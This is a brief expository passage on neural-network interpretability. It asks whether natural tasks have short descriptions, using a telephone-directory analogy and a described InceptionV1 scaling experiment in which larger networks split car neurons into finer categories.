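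Neither Cammarata's optimism nor Lindsey's change of plan settles whether natural tasks have short descriptions. Each entry in a telephone directory is easy to understand, but the directory is still a long list. Similarly, if a network had a million neurons and each needed a 100-bit label, the labels would take 100 million bits, even if each one was clear. And a network that nobody can explain might be a messy solution to a task with a short rule.

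Cammarata's essay describes an experiment that trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds. The larger networks made finer distinctions instead of learning a shorter rule, as one would expect when the labels themselves distinguish sports cars from convertibles.
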